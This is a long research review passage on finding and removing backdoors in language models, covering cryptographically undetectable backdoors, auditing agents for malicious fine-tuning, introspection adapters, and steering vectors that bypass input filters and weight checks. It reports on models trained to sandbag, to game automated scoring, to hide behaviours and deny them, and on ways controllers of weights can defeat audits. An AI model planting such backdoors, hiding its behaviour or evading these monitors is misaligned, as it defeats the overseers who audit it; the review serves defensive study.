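When the scanner missed a backdoor, it had usually failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked it outside the top ten. The scanner did better than two earlier methods on the same models. One of those methods, BAIT, detected 43% to 92% of the backdoors in three model families but failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth.

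Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. It can miss other kinds of triggers, including those that developers add as a fingerprint to identify their own models. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model cannot use it. Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends combining it with other defences.

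None of the scanner's tests involved a backdoor that switches off refusals. Such a backdoor could be harder to find because its output depends on the user's request. The scanner's questions are also harmless, so it would have little to measure if the model answered them normally with or without the trigger. WeightWatch has an advantage here because it was tested on this kind of backdoor.

Triggers based on meaning are also hard to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a simplified version of the leakage step on a backdoor that responds to an obsession with a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only 1 of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used short outputs and a single setting, so Microsoft's wider search might have done better. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers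 such as "the year is 2028" from the model's activations. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

An attacker could also train a model to ignore partial triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better methods may catch some of the backdoors that these scanners miss. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable in practice if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could add a backdoor and sell applicants a tiny change to their details that guarantees approval.

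One of their constructions works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature and, if so, overrides the model's decision. Someone without the secret key for making such signatures would need an impractical amount of computation to find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It covers testers who can only query the model, but someone who reads the weights might notice the added component.

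Their stronger theorem covers a detector with access to the weights, the design and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, which trains a small network with one hidden layer to make yes-or-no decisions:

*h*(*x*) = sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))

The numbers in *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random, and training sets only the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the random numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern but follows the rest of the method exactly. Adding a secret key to *x* then shifts every angle by about half a turn. Since cos(*θ* + π) = −cos *θ*, every term changes sign, which reverses the decision.

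A detector could distinguish these numbers from truly random ones only by solving a problem at least as hard as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The theorem assumes that no efficient algorithm for this problem exists, and much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same difficulty. The attacker must also control the random numbers, so a customer could prevent this particular attack by supplying them or verifying where they came from.

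The theorem does not show that ordinary backdoors are undetectable. The backdoors that WeightWatch and Microsoft's scanner found came from training on poisoned data or feedback, and Goldwasser and colleagues thought that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. The stronger theorem also does not apply to today's language models, because their training repeatedly changes the random starting weights. The researchers called it a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

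Kaneko has since proved that if a backdoor enters a model only through the labels on its training examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule that distinguishes triggers from other inputs. These labels tell the model when to respond normally and when to misbehave. The training process has to learn the rule to install the backdoor, and the defender could run the same process. An attacker therefore cannot install a backdoor whose rule is too hard for such a defender to learn.

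Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attacker used a secret rule to sort lists of 16 numbers into triggers and harmless inputs. When the rule depended on one of the numbers, the backdoored models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned to recognise triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16, both sets of models stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

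This helps only a defender who already has representative examples of the trigger at work, which are often the hardest thing to obtain. It also doesn't cover changes made directly to the weights. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Microsoft's scanner would probably have trouble detecting a backdoor like this, because there might be no poisoned examples for the model to leak.

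### Removing a backdoor without finding it

It may be possible to remove a backdoor that nobody can detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

They illustrate the idea with a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo *n*, so that results wrap around as on a clock. The program gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y* safely, a user picks a random number *u* and has the program compute *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, then add the two results, which cancels out *u*. With *n* = 100, *x* = 20, *y* = 30 and *u* = 57, the first two results are 77 and 73. Their sum is 150, which wraps around to the correct answer of 50.

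All three steps are correct about 0.85³ = 61% of the time. Repeating the calculation with new values of *u* and taking the most common answer makes an error increasingly unlikely. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 20 + 30 would gain little, because the user almost never asks the program that question directly.

Goldwasser and colleagues extended this approach to machine learning models and proved that it removes the influence of backdoors, including undetectable ones. The defender only needs to query the model. But the proofs require the correct answers to follow, at least approximately, a known type of mathematical rule, such as a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. Nobody has such a rule for the correct reply to a chat message, so the proofs do not cover language models. The researchers describe their results as preliminary.

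A simpler defence from the 2022 paper adds random noise to the input and averages the model's answers. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, that change has little effect. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows how much noise the defender will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger change. The paper also proves that anyone can rebuild a neural network so that it gives the same outputs but standard training no longer changes its weights, which would leave any backdoor in place.

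## Auditing fine-tuned models with agents and trained self-reports

A company that fine-tunes its own model for customers can examine the training data, the original model and the fine-tuned model before anyone uses it. An attacker can make harmful training data look harmless, so the company also has to find out what the model learned from the data.

### An agent that investigates each job

An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its own next step. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) uses an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 to audit fine-tuning jobs. The agent can read training examples, get a summary of the whole dataset, ask the original and fine-tuned models the same question, and run Python code. It can also test a model on a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, as written or adapted to a suspected attack.

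Adapting the requests matters because many of the altered models looked fairly safe on the standard ones. Two answered harmful requests only in a code they had learned during fine-tuning. In one audit, the agent worked out the code from three training examples and used it to send a harmful request to both the original and the fine-tuned model. The original model could not interpret the request, while the fine-tuned model gave a harmful reply, which the agent decoded.

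At the end of an audit, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 and explains its evidence. A score of 0 to 2 means the model behaved safely throughout, and 9 or 10 means severe and systematic failures. The provider chooses a threshold and treats any job that reaches it as malicious.

Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight attacks and five harmless models, all made through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The harmless models were fine-tuned on general instructions, examples of helpful replies, facts about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching. The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. With the best set, it detected the attack in 56.2% of the 160 audits of altered models, at a false positive rate of 1% in the 100 audits of harmless ones.

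| Tools | Detected at 1% false positives | Detected at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training examples | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Examples, questions and adapted benchmark | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus a summary of all the data | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus Python | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The agent did very badly when it could only question the models. Training examples helped more than any other single tool, because they gave the agent ideas about what to test.

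The jump from 4.2% to 56.2% in the last two rows probably exaggerates the value of Python. With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-alarm rate allows a single false alarm, so one or two unusually high scores can raise the threshold enough to lose most detections. At a 5% rate, the two sets of tools perform almost equally well. If the provider allowed no false alarms, the full set would detect only 6.2% of attacks.

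With all the tools, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least once. It had the most trouble with a model whose training data contained no visible hint of the attack. It also correctly explained how several of the other attacks worked.

Some of the high scores for harmless models were reasonable. The Kashmiri model occasionally failed to refuse a harmful request, though its answers weren't very useful or coherent. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it considered the training data false medical information. Harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a thorough auditor may find a real weakness in an honest customer's model. Whether flagging that model counts as a false alarm depends on whether the provider wants to find attackers or unsafe models.

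The detection rate also depends on which model does the auditing. When the auditor could only read training examples and question the original and fine-tuned models, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 20.3% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate, and OpenAI's o3 detected 16.6%. The researchers chose Sonnet over the larger Opus 4 because Opus's safeguards made it refuse to work with coded text or material about weapons. Hugging Face's staff had a similar problem when they investigated the break-in at their company. Sonnet 4 and o3 are now old, and a newer model might do better if it didn't refuse the task.

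### What the false positive rate means for a provider

Malicious customers are presumably rare, which makes even a low false positive rate expensive. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. With the best set of tools, the expected results are:

100 × 0.562 ≈ 56 malicious jobs caught

99,900 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms

About one alarm in 19 would be real, and 44 malicious jobs would go undetected. If 1,000 of the jobs were malicious instead, the provider would catch 562 of them and have 990 false alarms, so more than a third of the alarms would be real.

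The number of false alarms is very uncertain. One false alarm in 100 audits gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.03% to 5.4%. At the upper end, the provider would have about 5,400 false alarms. Even this range may be too narrow, because the 100 audits covered only five models. But the researchers deliberately included some difficult harmless models, so ordinary customers' jobs might cause fewer false alarms.

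An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 44% chance of passing, three attempts would give an 82% chance of getting at least one model through. Closing an account after its first alarm would make this harder, but most of the closed accounts would belong to honest customers.

Auditing each job several times can reduce false alarms. Egler and colleagues had ten agents audit the same model, then gave their reports to another agent, which investigated further and set the final score. Using only training examples and questions to the models, the agents together detected 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. But the trial was small, so false alarms could still occur in practice. If the true rate were 0.1%, the provider in the example would still have about 100 false alarms and catch about 49 malicious jobs.

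A single audit with those two tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the average fine-tuning job in the study cost $120. Ten audits and a final review would therefore cost at least $11 per job, or $1.1 million for 100,000 jobs. The provider could save money by auditing every job once and repeating the audit only for flagged jobs, but it would then have no second chance to catch attacks that the first audit missed.

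The agent also reads text that the attacker wrote, which could include instructions meant to mislead it or be too obscure for it to understand. The researchers' own attempts to distract the agent failed, but they warn that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service on which the researchers tested the agent. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the service stopped accepting new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so there will still be altered models to audit.

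### Training a model to describe what it learned

A provider could also ask the fine-tuned model what it has learned. Models sometimes answer such questions correctly, but *Did you lie?* (2026) concluded that these self-reports were often too unreliable for real audits. The researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and a version of it trained to have a secret objective, 22 yes-or-no questions about hidden aims and trained behaviours.

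In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to make the answers more reliable through training. They first made 682 fine-tuned models, each with a chosen behaviour. One gave advice like a dishonest car mechanic who plays down safety problems. Another added mistakes when asked to correct spelling.

They then trained an introspection adapter, a single LoRA adapter that makes these models describe their own behaviour. Each training step combines three sets of weights:

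*W* + Δᵢ + *A*

Here *W* is the original model, Δᵢ is the change that gave model *i* its behaviour, and *A* is the introspection adapter. The researchers ask the combined model a general question, *x*, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. They already know the right answer, *y*, and adjust *A* to make that answer more likely by reducing

loss = −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *W* + Δᵢ + *A*)

averaged over many models and questions. Only *A* changes during this training.

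Suppose the researchers ask both the car mechanic and the spelling model whether they have any unsafe behaviours. The question, *W* and *A* are the same, but the correct answers differ, so the adapter can get both right only by using information in Δᵢ. To audit a new model, the provider replaces Δᵢ with that model's change and asks the same kinds of question, without needing the customer's training data.

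After the first stage of training, the adapter tended to invent behaviours. The researchers therefore collected reports from models they had kept out of that stage, had another model score the reports for accuracy, and trained the adapter to favour accurate reports over inaccurate ones. This made correct reports more common.

The adapter seems to draw out knowledge that the models already have. In one experiment, adding a single trained vector at one layer of a smaller model more than doubled its rate of correct reports. Larger models also benefited more. Of three Qwen3 models tested with the adapter, the smallest (0.6 billion weights) reported correctly 37.7% of the time and the largest (14 billion) 77.3%. Without the adapter, all three stayed below 10%. These figures are for new behaviours of the same general kinds as those in training. The models did much worse on unfamiliar kinds.

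### Results on AuditBench

*AuditBench* (2026) is a harder test consisting of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. Its developers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An investigating agent can chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right.

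With an introspection adapter, the agent succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method that examined a model's internals. The adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, or 89%. The agent succeeded less often partly because it had difficulty telling the correct descriptions from the false ones. Agents had similar problems with other tools in the benchmark. One tool's summary described a model's growing enthusiasm over a conversation, which agents mistook for a habit of agreeing with users. Some tools also distracted agents from questions that would have worked. On the hardest group of models, the agent did worse with 9 of 12 tools than with chat alone.

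One of the better tools makes a model write messages as if it were the user, much like the first step of Microsoft's backdoor scanner. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. When it wrote users' messages, many of them mentioned working there, which led the agent to compare how the model treated staff from different companies. The agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts with the tool, but rarely without it.

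The 59% for introspection adapters isn't directly comparable to the auditing agent's 56.2%. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses without losing points for wrong ones. A provider has to decide whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all, and may lose a customer if it guesses wrong. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves removing a model's refusals.

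### Results on covert fine-tuning attacks

Shenoy and colleagues also tested the adapter on nine models that answered harmful requests in code but behaved normally in plain language. For each model, they collected 100 self-reports and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 reduce them to the five behaviours that seemed most likely to be real. One of the five was correct in 57.8% of trials. The method succeeded at least once for seven of the nine models.

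The adapter was not trained on coded text or on models trained to stop refusing. Its correct reports mentioned the missing refusals but not the code. Such reports could still be useful to a provider, which can hold back a suspicious model without knowing how to activate its hidden behaviour. But the 57.8% figure was measured only on altered models. To use these reports to flag altered models, a provider would also need to know how often harmless models produce them.

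The UK AI Security Institute made two models that sandbag, or deliberately perform below their ability, and ten earlier methods failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, 33.0% of these models' reports mentioned sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of the reports from AuditBench models, none of which had been trained to sandbag. A single mention is therefore weak evidence of sandbagging, though a high rate of mentions may be a useful warning.

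Shenoy and colleagues list false reports as a major limitation. When they attached the adapter to the original Llama model, the model often reported behaviours that belonged to the models used to train the adapter. A provider could collect reports from many harmless models and look for claims that are unusually common in a new model's reports, but it would need to collect new reports from the harmless models whenever it changed the adapter or the original model.

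The adapter can also fail to reveal the goal behind a model's behaviour. The researchers tried it on a model trained to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in AI training. The model reported 16 of its 52 related behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it, but never reported that it was trying to get a high score.

### Why the reports are inconsistent

The adapter's performance varies greatly between models. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (July 2026), Kutsyk and Zieliński tested it on eight versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. They asked each model 100 general questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as successful if at least one answer described the right behaviour.

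The adapter's success rate ranged from 1.00, on a model that inserts French phrases into English replies when the prompt contains some French, to 0.00, on a model that replies entirely in French when it sees a trigger. On the second model, at least 99% of the reports described behaviours that the model didn't have, so an auditor would get a confident wrong answer instead of no answer.

Even the adapter's perfect scores may overstate how well it works. Kutsyk and Zieliński concluded that during training it had probably seen both of the models on which it scored 1.00, though they couldn't confirm this. When they taught the French-phrase behaviour to a new model with different fine-tuning settings, the adapter's score fell from 1.00 to 0.10. A provider's customers may choose their own settings, so an adapter that works on one fine-tuning job may fail on another that teaches the same behaviour.

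Kutsyk and Zieliński instead propose training a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's own fine-tuning data. Their method, SAR, first compares the model's activations on the fine-tuning data with its activations on ordinary prompts. The average difference gives a direction that represents the learned behaviour. SAR then trains the model to answer questions about itself while keeping its activations partly aligned with that direction. It also discourages the model from performing the behaviour (for example, answering in French) instead of describing it.

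SAR averaged 0.66 across the eight models, compared with 0.39 for the introspection adapter, and false reports fell from 59% of all answers to 29%. Human raters who checked the automated judgements also found fewer false reports with SAR, but the reduction was smaller. SAR needs the fine-tuning data, which a provider has, and new training for every job. Both methods often invented a trigger even when they described the behaviour correctly.

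SAR's reports seem to depend on what the model has learned, rather than just summarising the fine-tuning data. The researchers tested this by applying SAR at five points in the training of the model that switches to French. The data was the same each time, but SAR's success rate stayed at 0.08 or below until the model had largely learned the behaviour, then jumped above 0.50.

Part of the trouble with shared adapters may be that they memorise the models they train on. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found signs of this within 300 training steps. Their remedy is to create extra training models by blending the weights of existing ones:

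*W*(blend) = *λW*₁ + (1 − *λ*)*W*₂

With *λ* = 0.5, for example, each weight is the average of the two originals. The blended model tends to show both behaviours, so its correct description combines the two. Blending therefore provides new examples without further fine-tuning. On AuditBench, it raised the rate of correct reports by 4.7 percentage points, a modest gain compared with the swings that Kutsyk and Zieliński observed. It also helped when new models had different fine-tuning settings from those in training.

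### Who controls the weights

The main limit on introspection adapters is that whoever controls the released weights can make the audit fail while the model's behaviour stays the same. Merrill and zekem demonstrated this in June 2026 in *Defeating Introspection Adapters (and Why Threat Models Matter)*. In their hypothetical example, a clinic wants a model to interview patients and finds one that another company has secretly trained to steer patients towards the company's own drugs. The company also prepared the file that the clinic examines, so the clinic can't rely on the adapter to expose this.

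When Merrill and zekem described the attack to Shenoy, they learned that the adapters' developers had designed them for a provider that runs the fine-tuning itself and keeps the weights. Its customers supply only data, so they cannot carry out this attack. Both sides can be right about the method because they assume different things about what the attacker can change.

Merrill and zekem argue that other audits of a model's internals may have the same weakness. They ask researchers to state what an attacker can change and when. WeightWatch's developers acknowledge a similar problem with their comparison of weights.

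A provider still has to protect the weights from its own staff and from intruders. It could hash them as soon as training ends, then check the hash before the audit and again before customers use the model. This would reveal changes made after training, but not interference during training. A company that lets customers upload their own LoRA adapters is in a weaker position, closer to the clinic's, because the customers controlled those weights before uploading them.

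The clinic can still test the model's behaviour, which the attack leaves unchanged, but it probably doesn't have the training data. In Egler and colleagues' trial, the agent detected only 1.4% of attacks when it could only question the two models, compared with 19.4% for the standard benchmark alone. If the seller offers to share the training data, the clinic can't easily confirm that it is complete.

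Having the original model for comparison would help auditors. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method that gives the original and fine-tuned models the same list of tasks and looks for tasks on which their answers differ suspiciously. It uses only the models' outputs, so hiding a change in the weights would not affect it. However, harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's answers, and the method can miss an attack on a task that isn't on the list.

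## Training a model to notice changes to its activations

Hashes, comparisons of weights and audits of fine-tuned models look for changes that remain in the model's weights. A steering vector leaves no such change. It affects a model only while the software running the model keeps adding it to the activations. At one layer, the software replaces a token's running total, *h*, with

*h′* = *h* + *αv*

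where *v* is the vector and *α* its strength. Every later layer then works from *h′*. Researchers often make *v* by recording the model's activations on one kind of text and subtracting its average activations on another. A vector made from text about violins, for example, makes the model more likely to bring up violins, and other vectors make it more likely to answer requests it would normally refuse. Since the text and the weights stay the same, input filters and checks of the weights both pass, as does a scan carried out before someone adds the vector.

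Developers often use steering vectors for legitimate purposes, such as adjusting a model's style or making it more honest, but even these vectors can affect safeguards. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors made by a common method reliably changed how often jailbreaks succeeded, especially in larger models. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that someone can also poison a vector that users share, so that it works as advertised but weakens the model's refusals.

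### How much a vector stands out

Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. They first worked out how detectable a vector should be. Activations vary from prompt to prompt, and a matrix, Σ, describes how much they vary in each direction. If the variation follows a normal distribution, the best possible detector depends on a signal-to-noise ratio:

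SNR = *α*√(*v*ᵀΣ⁻¹*v*)

Suppose *v* has length 1 and *α* is 2. If *v* lies along an axis where the activations have a variance of 0.25, the ratio is 2 × √(1/0.25) = 4. Along an axis with a variance of 4, it is 2 × √(1/4) = 1. An intervention of the same size is easier to detect where activations normally vary less. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector would catch about 95% of interventions in the first case and 9% in the second.

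That detector would know the vector and the activations to expect without it. A language model has neither, so training has to teach it an approximation. The formula still makes two useful predictions, that detection should rise steeply once a vector is strong enough and that it should depend on the vector's direction. The first held for Gemma 2 9B, which after training detected none of the vectors at strength 0.5, 56% at strength 1 and 94% at strength 2. (These vectors were not scaled to length 1, so the strengths don't match those in the example.)

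### What the trained models detected

Rivera and Africa trained a LoRA adapter for each of seven models. In half of the detection examples, they added a vector for one of 500 concepts, and the model had to report it and name the concept. In another 25%, they added a vector for one concept while the prompt suggested a different one. Another 12.5% had a random vector of the same length, and the last 12.5% had no vector. In both cases, the right answer was that there was nothing to report. They also mixed in an equal number of ordinary instructions to preserve the models' other abilities. Training took about four hours per model on one data-centre GPU.

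They then tested the models on 121 new concepts, including "violin", "justice" and "chess notation".

| Model | Detected before training | Detected after training | Concept named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| QwQ 32B | 5.8% | 94.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7% | 86.9% | 68.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
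| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false positive on clean inputs, but with 125 clean trials per model, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a separate experiment on where in the prompt to add the vector, Gemma 2 9B had false positive rates of 4% to 6%.

The models also had to be asked about changes in each test, with a question such as "Do you detect any injected thoughts?" Ordinary users have no reason to ask this, so an operator would have to ask it separately. An attacker who steered only certain conversations could avoid steering the model during the operator's check.

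The trained Gemma learned to recognise one family of vector directions rather than interference in general. Rivera and Africa tested it on vectors for the same concepts, made by several other methods and scaled to the same length. It detected 89% to 96% of those that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors (a cosine similarity of about 0.8 or more), but only 1% to 9% of those with a similarity below 0.3. It detected no random vectors.

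The training examples taught the models to ignore random vectors, although an operator would want to know about any vector they had not approved. Rivera and Africa acknowledge that an attacker could use vectors the model does not recognise. Some of the vectors it missed may also steer poorly, which would make them less of a threat. The detection tests used vectors for concepts and did not include one designed to stop refusals. Steering that stops refusals matters most for detecting jailbreaks, and the tests don't show how well the models would report it.

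Inside Gemma, the trained layers turn different concept vectors towards one shared direction. Their similarity to that direction rises from about 0.2 where the vector enters to 0.75 at the last layer, and the model then converts the result into a report. When the researchers added a prediction of the turned vector directly to the last layer, the model was as likely to report an injection as in a normal steered run. Adding the original vector at that layer did not have this effect.

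### Detection without resistance

Rivera and Africa found that models became easier to steer after being trained to detect steering. They gave five models 150 factual questions from the PopQA dataset and steered them towards a particular wrong answer. All five gave that answer more often after detection training. The rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6% for Gemma 2 9B and from 24.2% to 28.6% for Qwen 2.5 7B, the least affected model.

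Part of the increase is less worrying, because strong steering often made the untrained models write nonsense, which did not count as the wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the untrained Qwen 2.5 32B's replies were incoherent. The trained models stayed fluent but often gave the wrong answer the vector steered them towards, which is harder for a user to spot than nonsense.

The safety test had a worse result. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to Qwen 2.5 32B, the best detector of the seven models, with and without a vector that encourages compliance.

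| Steering strength | Compliance before detection training | Compliance after detection training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 23% |
| 4 | 2% | 34% |
| 8 | 4% | 37% |
| 16 | 13% | 49% |
| 32 | 19% | 55% |

Detection training raised compliance from 1% to 23% without any steering. It also increased the effect of steering, which at the highest strength added 32 percentage points to the trained model's compliance, compared with 18 for the untrained model. This test covered only one model, and a program judged compliance by looking for typical phrases, but the difference is too large to be explained by sampling error.

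Rivera and Africa give two reasons. The first is that detecting a vector and answering a question use different computations. The model turns the vector into a report, but nothing subtracts the vector from the activations that produce the answer. This explains why detection doesn't help, but not why the models became easier to steer.

Their second reason is that the fine-tuning itself did damage. The adapter has to change layers that also store facts and support refusals, partly overwriting what they do. The rise to 23% without steering supports this, as does Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's finding that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. Giving another copy of Qwen the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning would show how much of the harm came from learning to detect vectors.

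The models' general abilities also declined, Gemma's the most. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73.9% to 51.1%, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Reducing the adapter's effect by a tenth did not lower detection, and Rivera and Africa call this a favourable compromise. But the mathematics score was still only 33.2%, far too low for a model in general use. Halving the adapter's effect raised the mathematics score to 78.1% but cut detection to 43%.

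An operator could avoid these losses by using the adapter only for checks. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) tests such monitors, which answer a question about the original model's activations. In one experiment, the researchers added either a fixed random vector or its opposite to the activations of Qwen3-14B, and the monitors learned to tell which one was added. Since every trial had one or the other, the experiment doesn't show that the monitors could distinguish a steered model from an unsteered one.

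### What models notice without training

Training would be unnecessary if models could already report interference reliably. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes tests of this ability in Anthropic's Claude models. The tests first appeared in 2025 and prompted much of the later research. Lindsey told each model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one. To succeed, the model had to report an injection and identify the concept injected, both before the concept appeared in its own text.

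Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without a vector, and the vectors did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions. But sometimes it denied an injection that was plainly affecting its words. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", the model once denied detecting anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported only 9 out of 100.

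Results were worse when the prompt didn't mention injected thoughts. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 said yes in 20% of trials without a vector and 42% with one. Only 2 of its answers in 50 steered trials suggested that it had recognised the concept. Opus 4.1 is now an old model, and Lindsey expected that the ability might improve as models became more capable.

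Some open models also have this ability, and their safety training appears to suppress it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma 3 27B reported 10.8% of injected vectors at one strength. Erasing its refusal direction (abliteration) raised this to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The paper suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as they learn to refuse. If so, abliteration could make a model better at reporting a steering vector. Training a single added vector, a less drastic change, raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without adding false alarms.

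In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found clear signs inside a Qwen model with 32 billion weights that it detected injections, but the signs faded in the final layers, and the model usually denied any injection. Giving it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An operator who relied on such reports would therefore depend heavily on the wording of the prompt.

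Tests of smaller models are easy to misread. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that steering Llama-3.1-8B made it more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The increase was almost exactly the same for a question about injected thoughts, so a "yes" to that question was not evidence that the model had detected one.

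To avoid this problem, they asked models which of several sentences had the vector. With ten sentences, a version of Llama with 1 billion weights chose correctly 9.6% of the time, no better than guessing. Training on examples raised this to 60.6% and lowered its MMLU score by only 2.4 percentage points, much less than Gemma's fell in Rivera and Africa's experiment. However, one sentence always has a vector, so a model can do well on this test even if it can't tell a clean run from a steered one.

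*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added "none" as a possible answer. Its three models, which had no special training, found the right one of ten positions in 44% to 66% of trials on average, using concepts the researchers had already selected because they worked best. The models wrongly named a position in 11% to 37% of clean runs, and Llama-3.1-8B did so in 87% when the positions were labelled with shuffled digits. The researchers also identified a small group of attention components that control whether a model reports a change at all. Resetting them suppressed reports even when the model still had information about the position.

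*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) found no such ability in eight open models with up to 15 billion weights. Across more than 78,000 measurements, the models' reports distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones no better than chance. Ferrara tested many kinds of alteration, while Zou and colleagues chose the layer, strength and concepts that gave the best results. This difference may explain much of the disagreement. An operator trying to detect a jailbreak cannot choose these settings, because the attacker does.

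Ferrara also trained a simple probe on the activations of two of the models. It detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75.0% in the other, compared with 50% for guessing. The activations contained information that was missing from the models' answers, which is a strong reason to read the activations directly instead of asking the model.

Even a correct report may not mean that the model has recognised interference with its activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these as injected thoughts. Even when offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, the models couldn't reliably distinguish manipulated prompts from injected thoughts. They may therefore be responding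 to anything unusual. An operator would then get false alarms whenever a user writes a strange prompt.

### Models that recover from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) looked for models resisting steering rather than reporting it. They steered five models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one case, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began writing about standing and sitting, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then gave a mostly relevant explanation, although the steering was still active.

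Llama-3.3-70B recovered like this in 3.8% of steered replies, and the four smaller models in less than 1%. None of the models restarted an answer in 7,892 trials without steering. Telling the 70B model to stop and get back on track if it went off-topic raised its rate to 14.8%. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often, but its restarts were no more successful.

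Much of this recovery seems to come from the model reading the text already in its response. An unsteered model given an off-topic opening also corrected itself, and more often than the steered model did. Checking whether the text is on-topic would help little against a vector that removes refusals, because a harmful answer to a harmful request is on-topic.

Resistance could also be unwelcome. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell an attacker's vector from one its operator added to make it safer. Researchers also use steering in safety tests, for example to stop a model from behaving as if it knows it is being tested. Rivera and Africa warn that these tests will become less reliable if models learn to detect steering. They suggest resistance would need its own training objective, which rewards correct answers despite the interference. Some methods for hardening refusals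 train against simulated interference in this way.

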